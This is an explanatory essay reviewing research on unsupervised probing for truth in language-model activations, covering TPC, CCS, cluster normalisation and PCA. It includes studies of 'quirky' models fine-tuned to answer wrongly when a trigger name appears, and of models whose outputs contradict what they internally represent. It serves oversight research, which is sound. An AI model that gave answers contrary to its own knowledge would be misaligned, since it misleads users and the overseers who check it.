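If v and m are at right angles and the noise is equal in all directions, TPC sorts the reviews by the extra word whenever v is longer than m.

Truth enters the contrast difference in the same way. The review's sentiment and the answer word together determine whether a text is true. Any other yes-or-no property of the shared text can produce a similar term if the model combines it with the answer word, so contrast pairs don't single out truth.

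Such a combination is an "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. No direction can classify an XOR perfectly from the two separate features alone, so the network must also represent the combination. Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the paper, suggested that models often do this. Sam Marks tried to prove him wrong in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024), but ended up agreeing with him.

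Marks used LLaMA-2-13B and statements about the locations of cities. Half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:", and half contained "not". A linear probe could detect almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present, although this combination has no obvious use. The same result held for random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed", a setup that closely resembles the test on film reviews.

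A probe can score 75% without detecting an XOR. If it detects whether either "Alice" or "not" is present, it gives the right answer in three of the four cases and is wrong only when both words are present. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, the probe did no better than 75%, so the trained weights must matter. But the effect is not universal. A commenter who tried a similar test on another model got at most 75%, and another reported that a probe on Pythia-70M, a very small model, exceeded 75% only at the last layer and at one stage of training.

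The replies to Marks give two kinds of explanation. The model may compute many combinations early on because some will be useful later. Or the combinations may be side effects. If the same parts of the network process "Alice" and "not", the presence of one word slightly changes how the network represents the other, and a probe can detect this difference if it is systematic.

The single features also had much more variance than the XOR in Marks's plots. "Not" appeared along the first principal component and "Alice" along the third, while the XOR became visible only from about the sixth. TPC can still find such a combination, because taking contrast differences removes features that are the same in both texts, and centring removes the constant effect of the answer word. A combination that was minor in the original activations can then have the most variance.

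Ignoring scale would not solve this problem. Suppose the "Banana" and truth clusters are all centred at ±1, but the standard deviation is 0.2 for the "Banana" clusters and 0.5 for the truth clusters, because the model is unsure about some reviews. The BSS loss is then about 0.08 for "Banana" and 0.37 for truth, whatever the scale of either direction. The ratio method from the previous section could also fail, since the interaction takes exactly opposite values in the two texts. Farquhar and colleagues tested neither method.

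### Clustering before normalising

Laurito and colleagues propose cluster normalisation as a remedy, which uses the part of the extra word's effect that both texts share to remove the part that differs between them.

1. Average the two activations in each pair. In the model above, this gives wu, because the effects of truth and the answer word cancel.
2. Group these averages with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that doesn't need to know the number of clusters in advance.
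3. Within each cluster, normalise the "positive" texts and the "negative" texts separately, using their own means and standard deviations.
4. Run TPC or CCS as usual.

In the next example, v = (4, 0) and m = (0, 2). For simplicity, it leaves out the division by the standard deviations.

| Review | Extra word | One mean for the whole dataset | One mean for each cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | Banana | (4, 2) | (0, 2) |
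| Unfavourable | Banana | (4, −2) | (0, −2) |
| Favourable | Shed | (−4, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Unfavourable | Shed | (−4, −2) | (0, −2) |

If we subtract one mean from the whole dataset, the extra word contributes a variance of 16 and truth contributes only 4. Subtracting each cluster's own mean instead removes the variance from the extra word, leaving only the variance from truth.

Laurito and colleagues repeated the tests with random words and with Alice's stated opinion, using film reviews and Mistral-7B. They used the new normalisation only to find the direction. They used ordinary normalisation for the test questions, because these may not belong to any cluster found in training. The table gives accuracy on sentiment in per cent.

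| Added feature | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | TPC | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Random words | CCS | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Alice's opinion | TPC | 68 | 69 | 85 |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56 | 77 | 85 |

The method also generally helped on five other models, though less with Alice's opinion than with random words. On Phi-2, it worsened the results with Alice's opinion. The method made almost no difference when only the instructions changed, since there was no added feature to remove.

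Even perfect clustering would not remove every interaction. The extra word might change the effect of truth, which would add a term wyz to the contrast difference. The remaining signal would then be y(m + z) in the "Banana" cluster and y(m − z) in the "Shed" cluster. Both average to zero when the clusters are balanced, so centring removes neither. If z is perpendicular to m and longer than m, TPC selects z and scores 50%.

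### Why did Alice distract TPC less?

With ordinary normalisation, TPC still scored 68% on Mistral-7B when Alice's opinion was included. Her opinion may have had less effect on this model. When asked directly, Mistral-7B classified 68% of reviews correctly without her opinion and 59% with it, a fairly modest drop.

Laurito and colleagues also failed to reproduce the result with Alice's implied opinion, and suggest that smaller models represent her opinion less clearly. Size probably isn't the whole explanation, because one mention of Alice's opinion was enough to mislead the methods on T5-11B, which is not much larger than Mistral-7B. The two models also differ in architecture and training, and the activations were taken from the output of T5's encoder but from a layer three-quarters of the way through Mistral. We can't tell from these experiments which difference matters.

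The gain from 68% to 69% was small even though a better direction was available, since CCS reached 77% with the same normalisation. Some other direction, perhaps unrelated to Alice, probably still had more variance. Removing Alice's opinion may not explain all of the improvement in CCS. With ordinary normalisation, most CCS runs scored near chance on sentiment, but only a few followed Alice.

In the test with Alice's implied opinion, adding her examples to the prompt reduced Mistral-7B's own accuracy on companies from 96% to 39%, because the model was asked what Alice would answer. TPC still classified every company correctly. This is encouraging because these methods are meant to recover the right answer even when the model's output is wrong.

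### When clustering removes truth

Cluster normalisation assumes that the average of a pair's two activations contains no information about which text is true. Laurito and colleagues say that this seems to hold in practice but needs more investigation. It could fail for film reviews, because both texts in a pair contain the whole review, so its sentiment probably affects both activations and remains in their average. HDBSCAN could then group the reviews by sentiment, with favourable reviews in one cluster and unfavourable ones in the other.

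In the example above, the favourable cluster would have contrast differences of (4, 2) and (−4, 2). Subtracting their mean, (0, 2), leaves (4, 0) and (−4, 0). The same happens in the unfavourable cluster. The subtraction has removed the difference due to truth and kept the one due to the extra word, which is the opposite of the intended result. Similar problems arise whenever questions with the same answer have similar texts.

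Centring small clusters removes some of the truth signal by chance. Laurito and colleagues allowed clusters as small as five pairs. If the answers are balanced and unrelated to the clusters, centring a cluster of n pairs removes on average 1/n of the variance due to truth, or 20% for five pairs. On average, one in sixteen clusters of five has the same answer for every pair, and centring then removes the truth signal completely. Larger clusters reduce this loss but may mix different distracting features.

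### Does newer unsupervised elicitation have the same problem?

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wider range of methods, including TPC, CCS and bootstrapped few-shot prompting. In bootstrapped few-shot prompting, a model labels some examples, then labels them again with its earlier labels in the prompt. They used this method in place of the algorithm from Wen and colleagues' *Unsupervised Elicitation*, which searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. Earlier work had found that bootstrapping produces labels of similar accuracy with much less compute, so it is a reasonable substitute, but the results are only indirect evidence about Wen and colleagues' algorithm.

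The first tests used Llama 3.1 8B and solutions to maths problems. Most methods' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points when the text indicated that a character agreed with a random solution. For most methods, adding extra punctuation changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense changed it by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the character's opinion was more salient to the model, but they inferred this from the drops in accuracy and the tests don't independently confirm it.

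The next tests used naturally occurring features. LIAR is a dataset of political statements labeled separately for factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked about factual correctness, nearly every method's answers still matched political leaning better. The exceptions combined many principal components instead of relying on the first. But these combinations failed on Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments. Even when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness, most methods' answers matched toxicity at least as well. Bootstrapped prompting was the exception.

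Probes trained on labelled but easier examples failed in the same ways, so a few labels from another task don't reliably solve the problem. Ignoring the scale of activations doesn't reliably solve it either. Bootstrapped prompting uses only the model's output probabilities, which are the same in any equivalent network, but it still followed political leaning on LIAR. Canavan and colleagues also gave every probe in a combination the same variance, but this did not improve the results. Their experiments with cluster normalisation did not change their overall conclusions.

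Another test mixed maths problems with political opinions that have no objectively correct answer. A method should be confident about the maths and uncertain about the opinions, but no unsupervised method managed this reliably. The research summary *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports that some methods had learned to separate maths from politics. Bootstrapped prompting ended up marking every liberal answer as correct.

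TPC and CCS did much worse than with balanced data when every maths solution in the training data was correct, but as well or better when every solution was wrong. Centring should remove truth in both cases. One possible explanation is that some wrong solutions are more obviously wrong than others, so the strength of the truth signal still varies.

The methods did worse on a more practical task, detecting malicious sequences of computer commands. Canavan and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to features such as answer length, which interfered even when the training data were balanced. They could identify these failures because they had labels for the test data. Such labels are often missing in the intended uses of unsupervised elicitation, so a method could pick out the wrong feature without anyone noticing.

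## In which models, layers and statements does truth stand out?

Truth often accounts for much of the variance in a model's activations on simple factual statements, mainly in the middle layers, when researchers add no distracting features. Even then, other features can account for more of the variance if the statements differ in wording, topic or the presence of "not".

### Pairs of plain sentences

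*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, a 2026 study of small models, compares true and false sentences that differ in one content word. It applies singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA, to the differences between their activations and keeps the top direction. This method needs no labels, for the same reason that the calculation with gendered words needs none.

Choosing the best of many layers can inflate results, so the study also corrects for this choice. With 100 balanced test questions and 32 layers whose errors are unrelated, the best layer would score about 60% by chance. The study estimates this effect with a permutation test, which shuffles the labels, chooses the best layer again and measures its accuracy. It then evaluates the direction on new statements.

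Some blocks of the network make truth harder to read along this direction. In 17 of 18 interventions on blocks, removing the component parallel to the direction made truth easier to read again, while removing a random direction changed nothing. The interventions presumably removed the parallel component only from what each block adds to the activation, since removing it from the whole activation would erase the signal. If so, these blocks add interfering information along the truth direction, and truth would be harder to find in a layer after them.

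### Why would a model learn a truth direction?

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that recording whether a sentence is true helps a model predict text, because false statements tend to appear near other false statements. A model that detects one falsehood can then predict that more are likely to follow.

They checked this in news articles with labels for whether each event happened. About 2.1% of event mentions had the label "certainly false". Two mentions from the same article both had this label 0.09% of the time, about twice the rate expected if they were independent. This is weak support, because such labels usually record whether the text presents an event as having happened. "The army did not attack" can be a true sentence about an event that did not occur, so the result may partly show that negations cluster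 together.

Their main evidence comes from small transformers trained on invented facts. Each training sequence contains two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. When there are many possible attributes, a model that distinguishes the two cases can reduce its loss on the last attribute by up to H(ρ) bits, where H is the binary entropy. This is 1 bit when ρ is 0.5 and only 0.08 bits when ρ is 0.99, the value in their main experiments. The models first memorised the facts and later, over a longer period, learned to separate true from false sequences along a direction.

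A simplified one-layer version shows how this can work. Attention adds one vector that depends on the subject and another that depends on the attribute. Projecting their sum onto any direction gives a subject score plus an attribute score, so the scores of "France, Paris" and "Japan, Tokyo" add up to the same total as those of "France, Tokyo" and "Japan, Paris". No threshold on this projection can therefore put both true sequences on one side and both false ones on the other.

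Normalisation solves this problem. In the trained model, the subject and attribute vectors partly cancel when they match, which makes the activation shorter. If all the relevant weights in the paper's formulas equal 1, the activation's squared length at the attribute is 2 for a true sequence and 3 for a false one. The part of the activation that marks the position in the sequence always has length 1 before normalisation. Dividing by the total length reduces it to 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 for true sequences and 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 for false ones, so its direction now separates the two. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, without normalisation, no direction separates them at this token in the simplified model.

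In this example, truth accounts for only about 0.4% of the normalised activation's squared length along that direction. A useful truth direction can therefore have little variance, so knowing why models represent truth is not enough to explain why TPC would find it.

In these experiments, the true statements are also the ones that give the attribute that usually follows the subject in the training text. If most of that text repeats a misconception, the same mechanism would classify the misconception as true.

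### Activations as mixtures of concepts

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, start from a more general theory. They show that, under certain assumptions, an activation is approximately

φ(x) ≈ Az,

where A is a matrix and each entry of z is the logarithm of a concept's probability given the text x. Their method tries to recover z from unlabelled activations. It offers an alternative to sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features that are rarely active together, but whose relation to human concepts has no clear theoretical basis.

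In principle, this approach avoids the scaling problem. If a rescaling multiplies every activation by an invertible matrix B, the mixing matrix becomes BA and z stays the same. But different pairs of A and z can give the same activations, so any such method needs further assumptions about z, and these could make the result depend on scale again. Such a method also returns many concepts, and someone must still identify which one, if any, is truth.

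The theory may explain why truth stands out for some statements and not others. Suppose the activations contain the log-probabilities that a statement is true and that it is false. For a true statement, the difference between them is about 6.9 if the model assigns a 99.9% probability to its being true, but only 2.2 at 90%. If the model assigns false statements the same probability of being false, the variance of this difference is about ten times as high at 99.9% as at 90%. Truth should then dominate the variance most easily for statements that the model classifies correctly with high probability. This inference from the theory is not one of its tested predictions, but it fits the earlier results on model size.

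### How the picture changes with size and layer

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) applied PCA to the activations of single statements instead of the differences between contrast pairs. Marks and Tegmark used LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and wrote datasets in which little varied except truth. One contains statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", while others translate Spanish words or compare numbers. In the two larger models, true and false statements separated clearly along the top two components.

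Whether truth stood out depended on which statements the researchers used and where in each statement they took activations. For the comparisons, they used only numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine, because the top components tracked the size of the numbers when the range was wider. They took activations from the full stop because, at the last word, the top components sometimes grouped statements by that word. Statements ending in "China", for example, formed a cluster whether or not they were true. The 7B model grouped comparisons by features such as the presence of the word "eighty".

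The separation also depends on the layer. In the 13B model, it was absent in the earliest layers and appeared quickly in the early-middle ones. For statements joined by "and" or "or", it appeared in later layers.

The direction from false to true sometimes differed between kinds of statements. In the 13B model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements had opposite directions, but in the 70B model they shared one. Within the 13B model, the directions for city statements and their negations were opposite in early layers, at right angles around layer 12 and the same in later layers.

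One possible explanation is that the early layers represent a close association between two words, such as "Beijing" and "China". This association goes with truth in "Beijing is in China", but with falsehood when the sentence contains "not". Similarly, the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to statements about cities had a correlation with truth of 0.85 for plain statements and −0.63 for negated ones. A direction that separates true from false statements in both cases therefore represents more than how likely the text is.

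### What happens when researchers change the activations?

Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the model uses these directions. They gave it two examples of Spanish translations with the labels "TRUE" or "FALSE", followed by a third translation to label. While the model processed the third translation, they shifted its activations along a chosen direction, far enough to turn the average false statement into the average true one or the reverse. The table gives the resulting change in the model's answer. A value of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labelled true ones, or the reverse.

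| Source of the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, cities and negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Logistic regression, cities and negations | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| CCS, cities and negations | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Difference of means, likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

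The difference of means is the vector from the average false activation to the average true one. It usually had the largest effect, although all three methods that used cities and negations classified the translations about equally well. This is further evidence that the best direction for reading a feature may not be the best one for changing it.

The last row is a reason for caution, because its direction had a substantial effect even though it came from text that was neither true nor false and differed only in how likely the final token was. For Spanish translations, truth and text probability have a correlation of 0.95, so shifting either could change the answer. The experiment also did not test a principal component, so it is only indirect evidence about the direction TPC would find.

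### Truth and the word "not"

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the changing directions with two separate vectors. Their model of an activation is

a = μ + τt_G + τp t_P.

Here μ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction t_G therefore has a plus sign for every true statement and a minus sign for every false one. The second vector, t_P, has the same signs as t_G when the statement is affirmative, but the opposite signs when it contains "not".

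| Statement | Truth | Part of the activation related to truth |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | t_G + t_P |
| Paris is in Japan | False | −t_G − t_P |
| Paris is not in France | False | −t_G + t_P |
| Paris is not in Japan | True | t_G − t_P |

Affirmative statements therefore separate along t_G + t_P, and negated ones along t_G − t_P. The dot product of these two directions is

(t_G + t_P)ᵀ(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|².

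The directions point in broadly opposite ways if t_P is longer than t_G, are at right angles if the lengths are equal, and point in broadly the same way if t_G is longer. We would expect the sequence that Marks and Tegmark saw across layers if t_G starts out shorter than t_P and grows relative to it.

The same comparison explains why mixing affirmative and negated statements can change the top component. With equal numbers of both kinds, the truth-related part of the covariance matrix is

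t_G t_Gᵀ + t_P t_Pᵀ.

If t_G and t_P are at right angles and no other direction has more variance, the top component points along the longer of the two. When that is t_P, splitting the statements at zero classifies all the affirmative ones correctly and all the negated ones wrongly, or the reverse, so accuracy is 50%. A modest rescaling could make t_G longer than t_P and raise the accuracy to 100%.

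Choosing the pairs carefully can avoid this. "Paris is in France" minus "Paris is not in France" gives 2t_G, because t_P cancels and subtracting each group's mean removes the constant effect of "not". *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* keeps both sentences affirmative. A pair of that kind, such as "Paris is in France" minus "Paris is in Japan", gives 2(t_G + t_P), which may not work for negated statements.

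Bürger and colleagues estimated the two vectors from labelled activations. In LLaMA3-8B, a randomly chosen true statement had a higher projection onto t_G than a randomly chosen false one 98% of the time. They also found a similar pair of directions in Gemma, LLaMA2 and Mistral models. Including statements in German, or statements with "and" or "or", did not add another large component. For a few kinds of statements, such as number comparisons, true and false statements separated only along t_G.

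In a PCA of affirmative and negated statements, the top two components accounted for more than 60% of the variance and nearly matched t_G and t_P. But the PCA was run on averages, which used labels to group the true statements and the false statements on each topic. Averaging removed most of the unrelated variation. In the raw activations, the same two directions accounted for only about 10% of the variance. The 60% figure therefore shows that truth has a simple structure, but it doesn't show that PCA would find that structure without labels.

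They also tested classifiers on topics left out of training. CCS, which used pairs of affirmative statements and their negations, averaged 85% accuracy, compared with 92% for the difference of means and 95% for logistic regression. Many of the errors in the researchers' own classifier came from the threshold. The classifier mislabeled about 200 city statements, all of them false, even though t_G separated true and false city statements perfectly. A good direction can therefore give poor accuracy on a new topic even when the threshold is set using labels.

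### PCA with a few dozen examples

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) used PCA in *Representation Engineering* to look for many concepts, including truthfulness, power and utility (how pleasant a situation is). For truthfulness, they asked the model to consider "the amount of truthfulness" in an answer and took the activation at the end of the prompt. They divided the examples into pairs, normalised the difference within each pair and kept the top principal component of these differences. They typically needed only 5 to 128 pairs. They computed the component without labels, but used labelled examples to choose its sign and the layer.

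Their pairs were often random, which loses most of the benefit of contrast pairs. If half the statements are true, a random pair differs in truth only half the time. In the two-cluster model, before normalisation, the variance due to truth is then 2|m|² and the noise is twice that of a single statement, so their ratio is the same as without pairing. If the paired statements always differ in truth, the variance due to truth is 4|m|², and anything the statements share also cancels.

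They tested the method on TruthfulQA, where the task is to choose the one true answer to each question. The table gives accuracy in per cent for LLaMA-2-Chat. The last column shows the range of averages for three sources of training examples.

| Model | Most likely answer | Model's verbal rating | Top component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31.0 | 32.2 | 55.0–58.9 |
| 13B | 35.9 | 50.3 | 49.6–54.2 |
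| 70B | 29.9 | 59.2 | 65.9–69.8 |

Zou and colleagues conclude that the models often give answers they represent as false. But asking the 13B model for a verbal rating of each answer's truthfulness worked almost as well as PCA on its activations. Much of the gap between that model's outputs and activations therefore came from how the researchers got answers from the outputs.

On six datasets, their method averaged 82% accuracy with a DeBERTa model, compared with 69% for CCS. They also changed the prompts and took activations from a word that named the concept, so this comparison does not show that PCA is better than the CCS loss. They note that their method occasionally did much worse than its average when the top component captured a superficial feature of a small sample.

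### How much do labels add?

The difference of means is a natural comparison for PCA. Given enough data, it recovers the effect of truth in the two-cluster model, whatever the shape of the noise. TPC is meant to find the same vector without labels, so the gap between the two methods roughly measures what TPC loses by not using labels.

Zou and colleagues compared PCA, the difference of means and logistic regression in LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, using the pleasantness of scenarios rather than truth. They measured how well each method's direction classified scenarios, how much adding it changed the model's text, and how much removing it reduced accuracy. PCA did well on all three tests, but the difference of means did best overall. Logistic regression classified scenarios most accurately, but its direction had little effect on the model's behaviour.

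*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) provides a comparison for truth. It introduced the models mentioned earlier, which give systematically wrong answers when "Bob" appears in the prompt. The researchers fine-tuned eight models, from Pythia 410M to Pythia 12B, on each of 12 tasks. In an addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high. They tested the TPC version of CRC, not BSS.

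The main test, like the one for VINC-S, applied probes trained on easy "Alice" questions to hard "Bob" questions. The researchers measured what share of the gap between Bob's wrong answers and the model's best knowledge each probe recovered. TPC and CCS both recovered 54%, compared with 72% for the difference of means and 75% for logistic regression on the same kind of contrast pairs.

In later layers, supervised probes that had worked well on Alice's questions sometimes switched to predicting Bob's answers. TPC and CCS rarely did this. If they worked on Alice's questions, they usually worked on Bob's too, so their accuracy on questions people can check was a better guide to their accuracy elsewhere.

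TPC needs no labels to find its direction, so it could also train on the hard questions and Bob's prompts. Adding them reduced the share of the gap it recovered from 54% to 36%. The share for CCS fell to 15%. The extra data may have introduced features that depended on the character's name and the difficulty of the question, such as an interaction between the name and the answer word.

The wording of the prompts mattered even more. The next table gives the share of the gap recovered in Mistral 7B. The "varied" prompts use a randomly chosen format for each question. The "varied, same ending" prompts also use different formats, but all end by asking whether the statement is factually correct.

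| Method | One format | Varied | Varied, same ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPC, easy Alice questions | 59% | 6% | 64% |
| TPC, all questions | 35% | −5% | 67% |
| Difference of means on contrast pairs | 87% | 71% | 78% |

When prompt formats varied, the labelled method still found a good direction, but TPC found almost nothing. Truth could therefore still be read from the activations, but it probably no longer had the most variance. Ending every prompt with the same question restored TPC's performance, and training on all the data then helped slightly, so whether extra unlabelled data harms TPC depends on the format. Normalising each format separately, as Burns and colleagues did, might also have helped.

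### Which conditions recur?

These studies used PCA on different kinds of data, and all of them used labels somewhere.

| Study | Models and layer | Data for PCA | Use of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and Tegmark | LLaMA-2; layer 15 for most 13B results | 354 to 1,980 statements in each of the main datasets, with the mean subtracted | To choose the layer and token |
| Bürger and colleagues | LLaMA3-8B, layer 12 | 12 averages for each type of statement, with topic means subtracted | To compute the averages and choose the layer |
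| Zou and colleagues | LLaMA-2-Chat; best layer on a small labelled set | Usually 5 to 128 pairs, with normalised differences | To choose the sign and layer |
| Mallen and colleagues | Pythia, Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B; earliest layer with nearly the best accuracy | Up to 4,000 contrast pairs | To choose the sign and layer |

The most consistent finding is that truth stands out best in the middle layers. Bürger and colleagues saw the clearest separation at layer 12 of 32 in LLaMA3-8B, 14 of 40 in LLaMA2-13B, 13 of 32 in Mistral-7B and 16 of 28 in Gemma-7B. Mallen and colleagues also found that middle layers worked better than late ones on prompts where the model answers wrongly. Burns and colleagues mostly used the last layer, so their results may understate what TPC can do. However, someone without labels would need another way to choose the layer, and choosing the one with the clearest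 clusters could favour a feature other than truth.

TPC also works best when the examples differ in little besides truth. Marks and Tegmark achieved this by restricting their statements, and Mallen and colleagues by ending every prompt with the same question. Choosing such examples requires knowing which other features matter, which is harder for questions that people cannot answer. The choice of token matters for the same reason, as the cluster of statements ending in "China" showed. CCS also depends on the examples. Schouten and Bloem attribute much of the variation in its performance to datasets that don't isolate a single feature that differs within pairs.

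Larger models generally had representations of truth that applied to more kinds of statements. In the tests by Mallen and colleagues, probes also recovered more of the gap in more capable models. But the largest model in these four studies has 70 billion parameters and dates from 2023. A more capable model might represent truth more clearly, but it might also represent more of the other features that could appear as the top component instead of truth.
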